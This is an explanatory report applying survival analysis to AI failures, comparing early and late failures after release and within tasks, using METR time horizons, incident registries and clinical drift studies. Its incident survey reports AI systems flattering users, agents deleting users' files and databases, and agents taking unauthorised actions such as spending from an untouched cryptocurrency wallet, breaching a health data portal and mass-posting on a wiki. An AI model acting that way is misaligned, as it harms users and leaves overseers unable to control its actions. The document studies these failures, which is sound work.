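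Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler within hours of an update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's timeline, in which the update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025 and staff noticed the problem the next morning. The update had accidentally brought back old instructions, one of which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

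OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. That day its "autoswitcher", which chooses the version of the model that answers each request, stopped working for several hours. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the next day that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users were also angry that OpenAI had removed older models from their accounts without notice. Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and all of them had access to it again by 12 August (Willison, 2025). A strict definition of failure would include the autoswitcher's malfunction but not the removal of older models, which was a business decision.

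In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. The first made the agent reason less by default, to shorten waiting times. The second was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic released with a new model, Opus 4.7. Broader testing later showed a 3 percent drop on one test.

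The other 2026 episode involved lost data. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of that model on 26 June. By 12 July, the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had an entry titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI confirmed "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. In these cases, users had given the model full access to their computers without a sandbox, a protected area that limits what a program can touch. While trying to change a setting for temporary files, the model could delete the user's whole home directory.

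| Fault | Change went live | Time until the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 3–4 days |
| Grok posts antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025 | 16 hours |
| GPT-5's autoswitcher breaks | 7 August 2025 | about 1 day |
| Claude Code reasons less | 4 March 2026 | 34 days |
| Claude Code loses its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Code answers too briefly | 16 April 2026 | 4 days |
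| GPT-5.6 deletes files | 26 June 2026 (preview) | no date given; incident logged by day 16 |

Most of these failures were early only if we count from the latest update. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for eleven months when it began to flatter people, and Grok was also an established product. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 were new models, although the instruction to answer briefly arrived the same day as Opus 4.7.

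The times in the last column mostly measure how fast each company noticed and acted. The Claude Code bug caused trouble from 26 March until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. If nobody had found it, the agent would have kept losing its reasoning at about the same rate, and there would have been no early peak. So updates can produce an early failure period only if companies fix the faults quickly. The failure rate then falls because of those fixes, which is called reliability growth, rather than because the weakest units drop out.

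The flattery may also have started before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If those conversations reflected the same tendency, the April update made an existing fault worse, and counting from 24 April understates how long the fault had existed.

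### What can a list of famous failures prove?

The number of failures that the public hears about depends on more than how often a system fails. At age t it is

reported failures = r(t) × n(t) × q(t),

where r(t) is the failure rate per task, n(t) is the number of tasks and q(t) is the chance that a failure becomes public. We want to know whether r(t) falls with age. The seven faults above tell us nothing about n(t), and q(t) is probably much higher at launch.

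A constant failure rate can look like an early peak if early failures get more news coverage. Suppose a model fails equally often in each month of its first year, but a failure in the first month is ten times as likely to reach the news. The first month would then account for about 48 percent of reported failures, compared with about 8 percent of actual failures.

High expectations can also increase the number of complaints. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) notes that AI companies made big promises while GPT-5 was delayed, and that bigger promises lead to greater public disappointment. Users who expect a breakthrough may report a wrong answer they would have ignored from the previous model.

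When a model is updated often, a failure can easily come soon after an update by chance. OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If these were at least a month apart, a failure on a randomly chosen day would have had a 43 percent chance of falling within 30 days after one of them, but only about a 4 percent chance of falling within three days. A gap of a few days is therefore much better evidence of a link than a gap of a few weeks.

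In most of these cases the companies found the cause, so there is little doubt that the changes were responsible. However, the list includes only changes that went badly, such as the April 2025 update, and omits the GPT-4o updates that caused no scandal. It also omits failures with no particular starting date, such as a weakness that someone discovers eight months after launch.

The list also counts each episode once, regardless of how much harm it caused. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so the flattering version could have given millions of bad replies in four days, though nobody has published a count. The GPT-5.6 episode involved a handful of confirmed deletions.

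A large audience can expose a fault sooner, as in the earlier example of a rare drug combination. When xAI first responded to the Grok posts, it credited X's millions of users with helping it identify such problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

### The Weber effect in drug safety

Drug safety researchers have studied a similar pattern since 1984, when J. C. P. Weber observed that reports of side effects from anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of their second year on the market and then declined. This became known as the Weber effect. Reports can fall even if the drug is as harmful as before, because doctors may watch an unfamiliar drug more closely and have less reason to report a side effect that is already well known. Growing sales can also add to the initial rise.

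In 2004 Hartnell and Wilson found the pattern again in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about anti-inflammatory drugs. But in 2014 Hoffman and colleagues examined reports on 62 drugs that the agency had approved between 2006 and 2010, and the reports for most of those drugs did not follow Weber's curve.

We therefore can't assume that attention always produces the same early peak, and we can't correct AI incident counts with a standard factor. A company could measure the effect of attention by comparing complaints with faults that its software logs automatically, such as commands that return an error. If complaints per task fell after launch while logged faults per task stayed level, declining attention would probably explain the drop.

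Complaints can also be hard to interpret when a fault is real. Anthropic began looking into reports about Claude Code in early March 2026, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff and tests did not reproduce the problems either. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

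### Incident registries and outage logs

Incident registries should depend less on fame, because they collect failures systematically. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 115 duplicates. Each record includes a supporting quotation and, where known, what the agent did, what triggered the event and whether anyone was harmed.

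The registry cannot give a failure rate by age, because Kumar and colleagues describe no field for a system's release date and have no figures for how much people used each agent. They warn that their counts depend on who publishes and should not be read as failure rates. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, which covers generative systems that took some action themselves. If the people running such a site tested every new product in its launch month, their reports alone could create an early peak in the counts.

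The share of harmful events also depends heavily on the sources. In the main analysis, 24 percent of the events actually harmed someone. This rose to 40 percent when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records. Security researchers often publish a weakness before anyone has exploited it. Only two of the 199 records from such disclosures in the full catalogue involved actual harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that happened without an attacker.

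Adding release dates by hand would not be enough. Suppose someone did so and found 40 incidents in the agents' first month and 10 in their sixth. If use had tripled in the meantime and the chance of a failure becoming public had dropped to a tenth, the formula above gives

r(6) / r(1) = (10 / 40) / (3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.83.

The number of reported incidents would have fallen by 75 percent, but the failure rate by only 17 percent. If reporting had stayed constant, the same counts would mean a 92 percent fall in the failure rate. Pan and colleagues would like registries to publish how many systems are in use, along with how many hours they work or how many times they call a software tool. Those figures would supply n(t), but the analyst would still have to estimate q(t).

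Other collections have the same gaps. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry with four broader ones, including the OECD's monitor. The main fields they list for these cover harm, severity and sector, among other things, but not the age of the system. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model, so most of these incidents presumably happened before release. Thirteen of them involve Mythos Preview and only one involves Opus 4.6, but without knowing each model's exposure, we can't tell which misbehaved more often. METR adds that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

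Outages are easier to count because providers of public AI services post them on status pages, where anyone can use them to calculate a mean time between failures. But that average covers a whole service, which may run several models of different ages, and like the other averages it could hide a cluster of outages after each launch.

An analyst could check whether failures cluster after release by matching outage dates to launch dates. The result would be hard to interpret, because a launch can bring a rush of users that overloads the servers even if the model has no defect. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) cites an analysis of 156 severe incidents in services that run AI models, in which 60 percent came from the inference engine, the software that runs the model. For those failures, it may be better to count time from the last change to the engine than from the model's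 release.

Paul and Nandy's own collection covers 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Staff took 12 minutes on average to notice a crash, but 4.2 days to notice that a system was still running but giving bad answers. At one company, an automatic job changed how a system indexed its documents, and the system gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days before a user complained. The collection includes only incidents whose cause someone eventually found, so the true average delay is probably longer. Paul and Nandy do not report how old the systems were or how much people used them.

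### Incidents that surface months later

AI failures can be reported months after they happen, as OpenAI's published agent incidents show. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), by mid-October 2026 the company had described 19 cases in which its agents took unauthorised actions. The earliest happened in January and the latest on 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. The four cases it added that week were all from June, and it did not learn of three of them until August or September. In one, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the money to make a payment.

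Outsiders can wait just as long to learn of a failure. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An analyst who dated that failure by its disclosure would place it about three months too late.

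Such delays can also make a steady failure rate seem to fall. Suppose a company's agents cause ten incidents every month. Staff find two of them within a month, five within two months, eight within three and all ten within four. A list compiled at the end of October would contain ten incidents from June, eight from July, five from August and two from September. A model released in June would therefore seem to have failed often at first and then improved rapidly.

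The cluster in May and June could partly be an effect of this kind. It could also be real, because OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring to all such activity. The published dates are not enough to separate these explanations. They are also weak evidence about failures after release, because several of the cases involved models in testing or internal use. The cryptocurrency payment, for example, happened in a test, although it fell on 26 June, the day the GPT-5.6 preview opened.

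The rules for disclosure also changed during the year. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in early September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, and that the company admitted it had not made this public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI's response that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Later that month the company published six incidents under a new framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). A rise in published incidents after that date could therefore reflect more disclosure rather than more failures.

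### Failures caught before release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Any failures it would have caused in its first weeks after release will not appear in incident lists. Life expectancy at birth similarly leaves out stillbirths, because a life table starts with live births.

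Stricter screening lowers the early failure rate that outsiders can see. Suppose a company builds 100 new versions of a model and ten have a defect that would cause a serious failure in the first week. If it releases them all, 10 percent fail. If its tests catch eight of the ten, it releases 92 versions and two fail, or about 2 percent. Users are safer in the second case, but the company is no better at building models without defects.

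Testing before release can also change when failures occur. Tests are most likely to catch faults that appear quickly under ordinary use, so a larger share of the remaining faults need unusual conditions or a long time to appear. If a system's record shows no early peak in failures, the company may have tested it very well, or nobody may have noticed the early failures.

OpenAI ran several checks on the April 2025 update before releasing it, but had no specific test for flattery. The small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch. OpenAI had a more specific warning about GPT-5.6. Its tests found the model slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected user data untouched, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6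 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic said it would test some changes for longer and introduce them gradually. If that works, fewer users will encounter a new fault in its first days, and future lists of failures may include fewer early ones. To tell how much of the improvement came from screening before release, outsiders would need to know how many versions a company held back and what was wrong with them. Health agencies publish stillbirth rates separately from infant mortality for much the same reason.

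## Do AI agents fail most at the start of a task?

Failures within a task are much easier to count than failures after release, because researchers can give an agent the same task many times and record every result. Age here means how far the agent has got through a single task. The best-known data come from METR, and two analysts have interpreted them as showing that an agent's risk of failure is highest at the start and then falls. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same data even if the risk never changed during a task. Studies that checked AI models' answers step by step, or turn by turn, suggest that the risk rises as the task goes on.

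### The time horizon as a survival curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation tests agents on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled professionals to do it and averaging their successful times. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which is about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

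Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated this curve as a survival function, with human time as the agent's age. An agent that completes a two-hour task has then survived for two hours. Ord proposed that the hazard is constant, which gives

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50),

where T50 is the 50 percent horizon. Each agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive substance does. If it succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, it succeeds at a quarter of four-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of small steps and every step had the same chance of ending the attempt.

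A constant hazard also implies that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Human results fitted less well. People succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so with a constant hazard their success rate would be 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was more than 20 percent.

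### Hamilton's Weibull curves

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

S(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^k).

As in the Weibull model of device recalls, a shape (k) below 1 means the hazard falls over time, and a shape above 1 means it rises. Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every AI model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. This result persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord puts the shape at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for humans. Newer models had much longer horizons but roughly the same shape.

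The table shows the success rates that each shape implies for an agent or person with a two-hour horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents would therefore do better on long tasks than the half-life model implies, but worse on short ones. Taken literally, the curve means each task has an early failure period. With a shape parameter of 0.6, an agent has a 16 percent chance of failing in the first 12 minutes of a two-hour task, compared with 7 percent if the hazard were constant.

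The difference is greatest for users who need high reliability. An agent with a two-hour horizon and a constant hazard would be 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 1.7 minutes. With a shape parameter of 0.6, that limit drops to about six seconds. The data can't confirm such a figure. The log-logistic curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

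### How constant risks can look like a falling risk

A falling hazard can also appear when the hazard is constant within every task, meaning an agent never becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for the agent, with a hazard of 0.20 per hour of human time, and the other half are easy, with a hazard of 0.01.

| Hours into the task | Hard tasks still on course | Easy tasks still on course | All tasks still on course | Average hazard per hour |
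|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.105 |
| 5 | 37% | 95% | 66% | 0.063 |
| 10 | 14% | 90% | 52% | 0.035 |
| 20 | 2% | 82% | 42% | 0.014 |

At the start, the average hazard is halfway between 0.20 and 0.01. After ten hours the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and they make up only 13 percent of those still on course. The average is then

(0.135 × 0.20 + 0.905 × 0.01) / (0.135 + 0.905) ≈ 0.035.

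It has fallen by two thirds because the hard tasks have dropped out. Fitting a Weibull curve to the success rates at five and ten hours would give a shape parameter of about 0.65, close to the value Ord reports for real agents.

This is the same heterogeneity effect as in the earlier batch of weak and sound parts, with tasks in place of parts. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives a similar example with hazards of 0.06 and 0.01, and applies it to released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. That decline might mean individuals reform over time, but it could also come from a mixture of people who had already reformed and people who never will. Ord raised the same possibility for AI agents in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

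METR's tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even when they take people about the same amount of time. METR reports that on tasks of 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If it had an even chance on every such task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3 percent of them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task several times, it always succeeded or always failed in 83 percent of cases. The figure would have been about 60 percent if success had depended only on the model and the task's length.

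Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI models. This is more likely to result from the particular tasks METR used than from agents hardly ever failing between the second and the thirtieth minute, as a survival curve would imply.

### What can repeated runs tell us?

The large differences between tasks don't prove that the hazard is constant within each one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out what METR's data can and can't establish. In Zhao's model, an agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

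p = exp(−Z × (t / s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, k is the true shape within a task, and Z is the task's difficulty, which is the same for every run of that task. With only one run per task, a steep early drop in the success curve could come from a low k or from large differences in Z between tasks. Zhao proves that a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with any true shape of 0.6 or higher, so the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, the true hazard was constant but the fitted shape was 0.53.

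Repeated runs help because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z × (t / s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t / s)^k).

So the chance that two runs both succeed at a task of length t equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. This factor is 2 if the hazard is constant (k = 1), 3.2 if k is 0.6 and 1.4 if k is 2.

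In the example with hard and easy tasks, a single run succeeds at 66 percent of five-hour tasks. Two runs at the same task both succeed on 14 percent of the hard ones and 90 percent of the easy ones, or 52 percent overall. A single run also succeeds at 52 percent of ten-hour tasks, which are twice as long. The repeated runs therefore recover the true shape of 1, although the single-run curve suggested 0.65.

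Zhao applied this method to two public releases of METR's data. For GPT-5 in the newer release, the factor was about 1.4, which corresponds to a shape of 2.2 (95 percent interval 1.3 to 3.8). None of the main analyses put the whole interval for the shape below 1, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard.

The evidence for a rising hazard is less consistent. Zhao looked separately at the models with horizons of at least 100 minutes. One analysis compared only runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share the same faults. In that analysis, the interval for the shape was entirely above 1 for all five models in the older release and for three of the five that had enough data in the newer one. But when Zhao used all pairs of runs and kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, the interval was entirely above 1 for three of the five models in the older release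 and none of the ten in the newer one.

Two other studies that Zhao cites also suggest that the hazard rises during a task. One found that the 50 percent horizon for four successful runs out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single successful run, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. The other, an anonymous paper under review, used a different method to allow for differences between tasks and also found shape parameters above 1. Both used METR's data, so neither is independent confirmation.

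Zhao's method also assumes that runs of the same task tend to fail together only because of the task's difficulty. If they share another cause of failure, such as a server problem, the estimated shape will be too high. The method further assumes that the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length and that the success curve is log-logistic. The first hour of an eight-hour task must also be as hard as a one-hour task. Otherwise, the shape describes how difficulty grows from short tasks to long ones rather than how the hazard changes within a task. METR's data can't be used to check this, because they record only whether the agent succeeded at the end.

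### Four experiments on longer tasks

Zhao tested that last assumption with arithmetic problems in which every step can be checked. The model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b, and repeatedly calculates

next number = a × current number + b,

using the next entry from each list. A 24-step problem is exactly the first half of a 48-step one. If length makes no difference, a model should get the first 24 steps right equally often in both versions.

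Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length. Zhao wrote down the main checks before seeing the results but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The fourth used gpt-oss-20b on problems of 48 and 96 steps, because shorter problems were too easy for it.

| Experiment | Steps checked | Extra runs correct in the shorter version (percentage points) | 95% interval |
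|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 15.5 | 10.7–20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | first 24 | 14.0 | 9.8–18.4 |
| Replication, recommended settings | first 24 | 12.8 | 8.3–17.6 |
| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | first 24 | 9.5 | 5.1–14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | first 48 | 31.5 | 26.0–36.7 |

In every comparison, the models did worse on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer problem. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right in the short version, but 573 of 800 did in the long one. In the replication with recommended settings, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 percent when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48.

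The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only 24 steps, it did 11.5 points worse than with short lists and the same number of steps. Asking for more steps without changing the lists made little difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the effect. The design can't show whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or went wrong in the longer reasoning that followed.

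The experiments also directly test whether the hazard rises within a run. If it were constant or falling, a model's chance of getting all 48 steps of a problem right would be at least the square of its chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was on average about 50 percentage points below that square, so for at least some problems, more of the risk came in the second half. The result was similar in the other Qwen3-8B experiments and weaker but still clear for gpt-oss-20b. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct number, its failure rate returned to roughly that of a short problem.

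This is better evidence of when failures happen than METR's curve, because Zhao could see the step at which each run first went wrong. But it comes from two open models doing arithmetic without tools. An agent writing software can test its work and correct a mistake, whereas Zhao counted a run as failed from its first wrong number. The start of a software task may also carry risks that the arithmetic problems lack, such as misunderstanding what the user wants.

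The results also weaken the case for a rising hazard in METR's data. If long software tasks come with more files and instructions, even their first steps may be harder than those of short tasks. Success rates would then fall faster as tasks get longer, making the estimated shape parameter too high. METR could check this by recording whether each run is still on track at a fixed point, and by building short tasks that are identical to the opening parts of longer ones.

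### Conversations under pressure

A chatbot's age can also be the number of turns in a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested nine models on questions they had first answered correctly. A scripted user then challenged each answer up to eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a false claim to be an expert. A conversation counted as failed at the model's first wrong answer, and as censored if the model was still right after eight challenges. The data cover 36,951 turns.

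Li and colleagues describe a risk of failure that accelerates as the conversation goes on. In a test of a warning system on 140 conversations, 88 failed, at turn 5.7 on average. If the hazard had been constant and the same share had failed, the average would have been about turn 3.9. Differences between conversations can't explain the delay, since mixing conversations with different constant hazards makes the average hazard fall over time. But the later hostile messages might have been more persuasive than the early ones, and eight in a row are not typical use.

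Another finding by Li and colleagues is more open to the heterogeneity objection. A sudden change of wording or topic between two user messages was associated with a much higher hazard, about 4.7 times as high for GPT-4o, but a larger cumulative total of these changes was associated with a lower hazard. Li and colleagues conclude that language models adapt to a conversation that shifts gradually. They argue that the result is not a statistical artefact, since two types of survival model both produce it.

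But both types use the same conversations, so they can share the same bias. A conversation reaches a high total only if the model has gone through several changes without failing, and those conversations may have had easier questions or a more robust model from the start. The total also grows with every turn, so longer conversations tend to have higher totals even if the changes don't protect them. A protective effect is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that conversations in the top quarter for total change typically failed after 4.2 turns, while low-risk ones lasted nearly eight.

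### The same problem after release

The failure rate of AI products could fall after release for the same reason as in the example of hard and easy tasks. Suppose half of new agents fail seriously at a rate of 0.20 per month, the other half at a rate of 0.01, and each company withdraws its agent after the first serious failure. The rate among the remaining agents would fall by two thirds in ten months, even though no agent had improved.

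Vaupel and Yashin make this point about machines, writing that the high failure rate at the start of a bathtub curve could be due to "a group of lemons". If the same were true of AI agents, a customer who chose one that had lasted ten months would still get a safer product on average, because most of the bad ones would be gone. But the company could not make a bad agent safer just by running it longer. It would have to find and correct the defect, or catch the agent in testing before release.

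An analyst could tell withdrawal from improvement by taking the agents still in service after ten months and comparing their minor failures per task, the kind that don't lead to withdrawal, in the first and tenth months. If the rate was as low in the first month as in the tenth, the overall decline in failures probably came from the withdrawal of other agents. If the rate fell while the agents' users and tasks stayed much the same, the agents probably improved.

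## Which failures come late in a system's life?

An AI system's tenth month can also be worse than its first. Infant deaths distort life expectancy because a long and much safer period follows them. An AI system may have no such period, because its predictions can lose accuracy as the world changes, and a change elsewhere in the organisation can cut off its data at any time. In ordinary software, security flaws often surface only some time after release.

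### When the world moves away from the training data

A model's training data end on a certain date, but the conditions it works in keep changing. Statisticians call this change drift. It should make failures more common as the model ages, if we count age from the last training.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested whether four standard types of model become less accurate over time, using 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data and measured its errors on later dates. Performance degraded in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. One neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler model remained accurate on the same data. The tests were simulations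 and did not track products in use. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review, cautions that the 91 percent does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

Evidence from real use is scarcer. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their settings. The table gives each system's AUC and calibration slope. The AUC is the chance that a system assigns a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The calibration slope is 1 if the predicted risks are spread out correctly and less than 1 if they are too extreme.

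| System predicts | AUC before release | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

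All four systems did worse later than in their first six months, the reverse of the pattern in infant mortality. The AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.04 between the two periods, whose midpoints are nine to twelve months apart. For the scan-based system, the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 14 percent before release to 17 percent in the first six months and 21 percent later. Calibration worsened sooner. At a calibration slope of 0.71, when the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, that patient's true odds are only about five times as high.

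Kopanitsa's single-author study covers one organisation, and the diagnostic system's drop in AUC is within the margin of error. The study also excluded systems that staff had retrained, so the results show how models age without maintenance.

A model's score can also fall because the mix of cases has changed. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model whose precision-recall score was 0.881 in the first month of testing and 0.777 over the full twelve months. But that score depends on how common denials are, and their share fell from 45 to 33 percent. The AUC, which doesn't depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

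To isolate the effect of age, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compares an old model with a newly trained one on data from the same year:

ageing effect = (AUC of new model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5).

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two years of emergency visits to an Australian hospital, then tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The old model had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 for one retrained every six months. The ageing effect is this gap of 0.018, or about 4.6 percent of the retrained model's 0.393 margin over chance (an AUC of 0.5), and part of it may come from the larger amount of data used in retraining. The old model's forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need were much worse, off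 by 7.4 beds a day compared with 4.0 for the retrained model.

Drift can build up unevenly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models from 2014 to 2023. They predicted death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and a monitoring system recalibrated them when their predictions worsened. Of the 12 recalibrations, four came in the first year and four in 2020, when the Covid pandemic began. The four in the first year could mean that the models fitted poorly from the start, which would be an early failure.

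Other systems show no clear ageing. *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography* reports that the share of modified diagnoses was 7.2, 8.4 and 6.1 percent in the first three years after a hospital introduced an AI system, with no significant trend. This share measures the system's errors only indirectly. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) found no significant yearly trend between 2021 and 2026 in how well six language models ranked possible drug targets. One precision score fell by about 0.01 a year in some tests, but not significantly more than a benchmark based on past clinical trials did.

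### Changes in connected systems

A model can also fail because someone changes the software or equipment around it. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging programs that the Mayo Clinic built and uses. Two stopped running. One, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, stopped receiving scans after a change to the text label that directed them to it. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving them when the technical architecture changed.

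Staff noticed both failures because weekly counts of runs dropped to zero. They reconnected the first program, so its fault was a recurrent failure. They retired the second, which had an alternative, so the same kind of fault ended its life. The clinic had released the first in 2022 and the second in 2021 and began close monitoring only in spring 2024, so both were probably at least two years old when they failed.

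Failures caused by changes to connected systems should occur at a roughly steady rate as a program ages, because the rate depends on how often other people make those changes. If a program relies on ten connected systems, each system changes twice a year, and 2 percent of changes break the link, we would expect 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.4 breaks a year at any age. The rate would rise if the program gained more connections.

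Partial faults are harder to notice than a complete stop. In Kopanitsa's systems, calibration got worse as more inputs, such as recent vital signs and laboratory results, were missing or late. The decline had little association with changes in the patients' demographics. These are correlations, but they suggest that some apparent drift comes from missing or late data rather than from changes in the patients.

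Some connection faults become rarer with age because staff fix them after installation. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a program for finding blood clots in the lungs left 13 of 59 scans unprocessed in one period and 6 of 46 in a later one. The share fell from 22 to 13 percent, but with so few scans the drop could easily be due to chance.

New equipment settings can cause failures even if every connection works. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* tested a commercial program on scans of an artificial head with three aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). The program gave inconsistent results when the radiation dose was outside a middle range, although specialists could see all three aneurysms at any dose above 2 milligray. If a hospital lowers its scan doses four years after installing such a program,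 the resulting failures will start only then.

### More users and rarer cases

Growth in use raises a system's failure rate only if new users bring harder or less familiar cases. A system that handles ten times as many cases of the same kind will have ten times as many failures, but the same failure rate per case.

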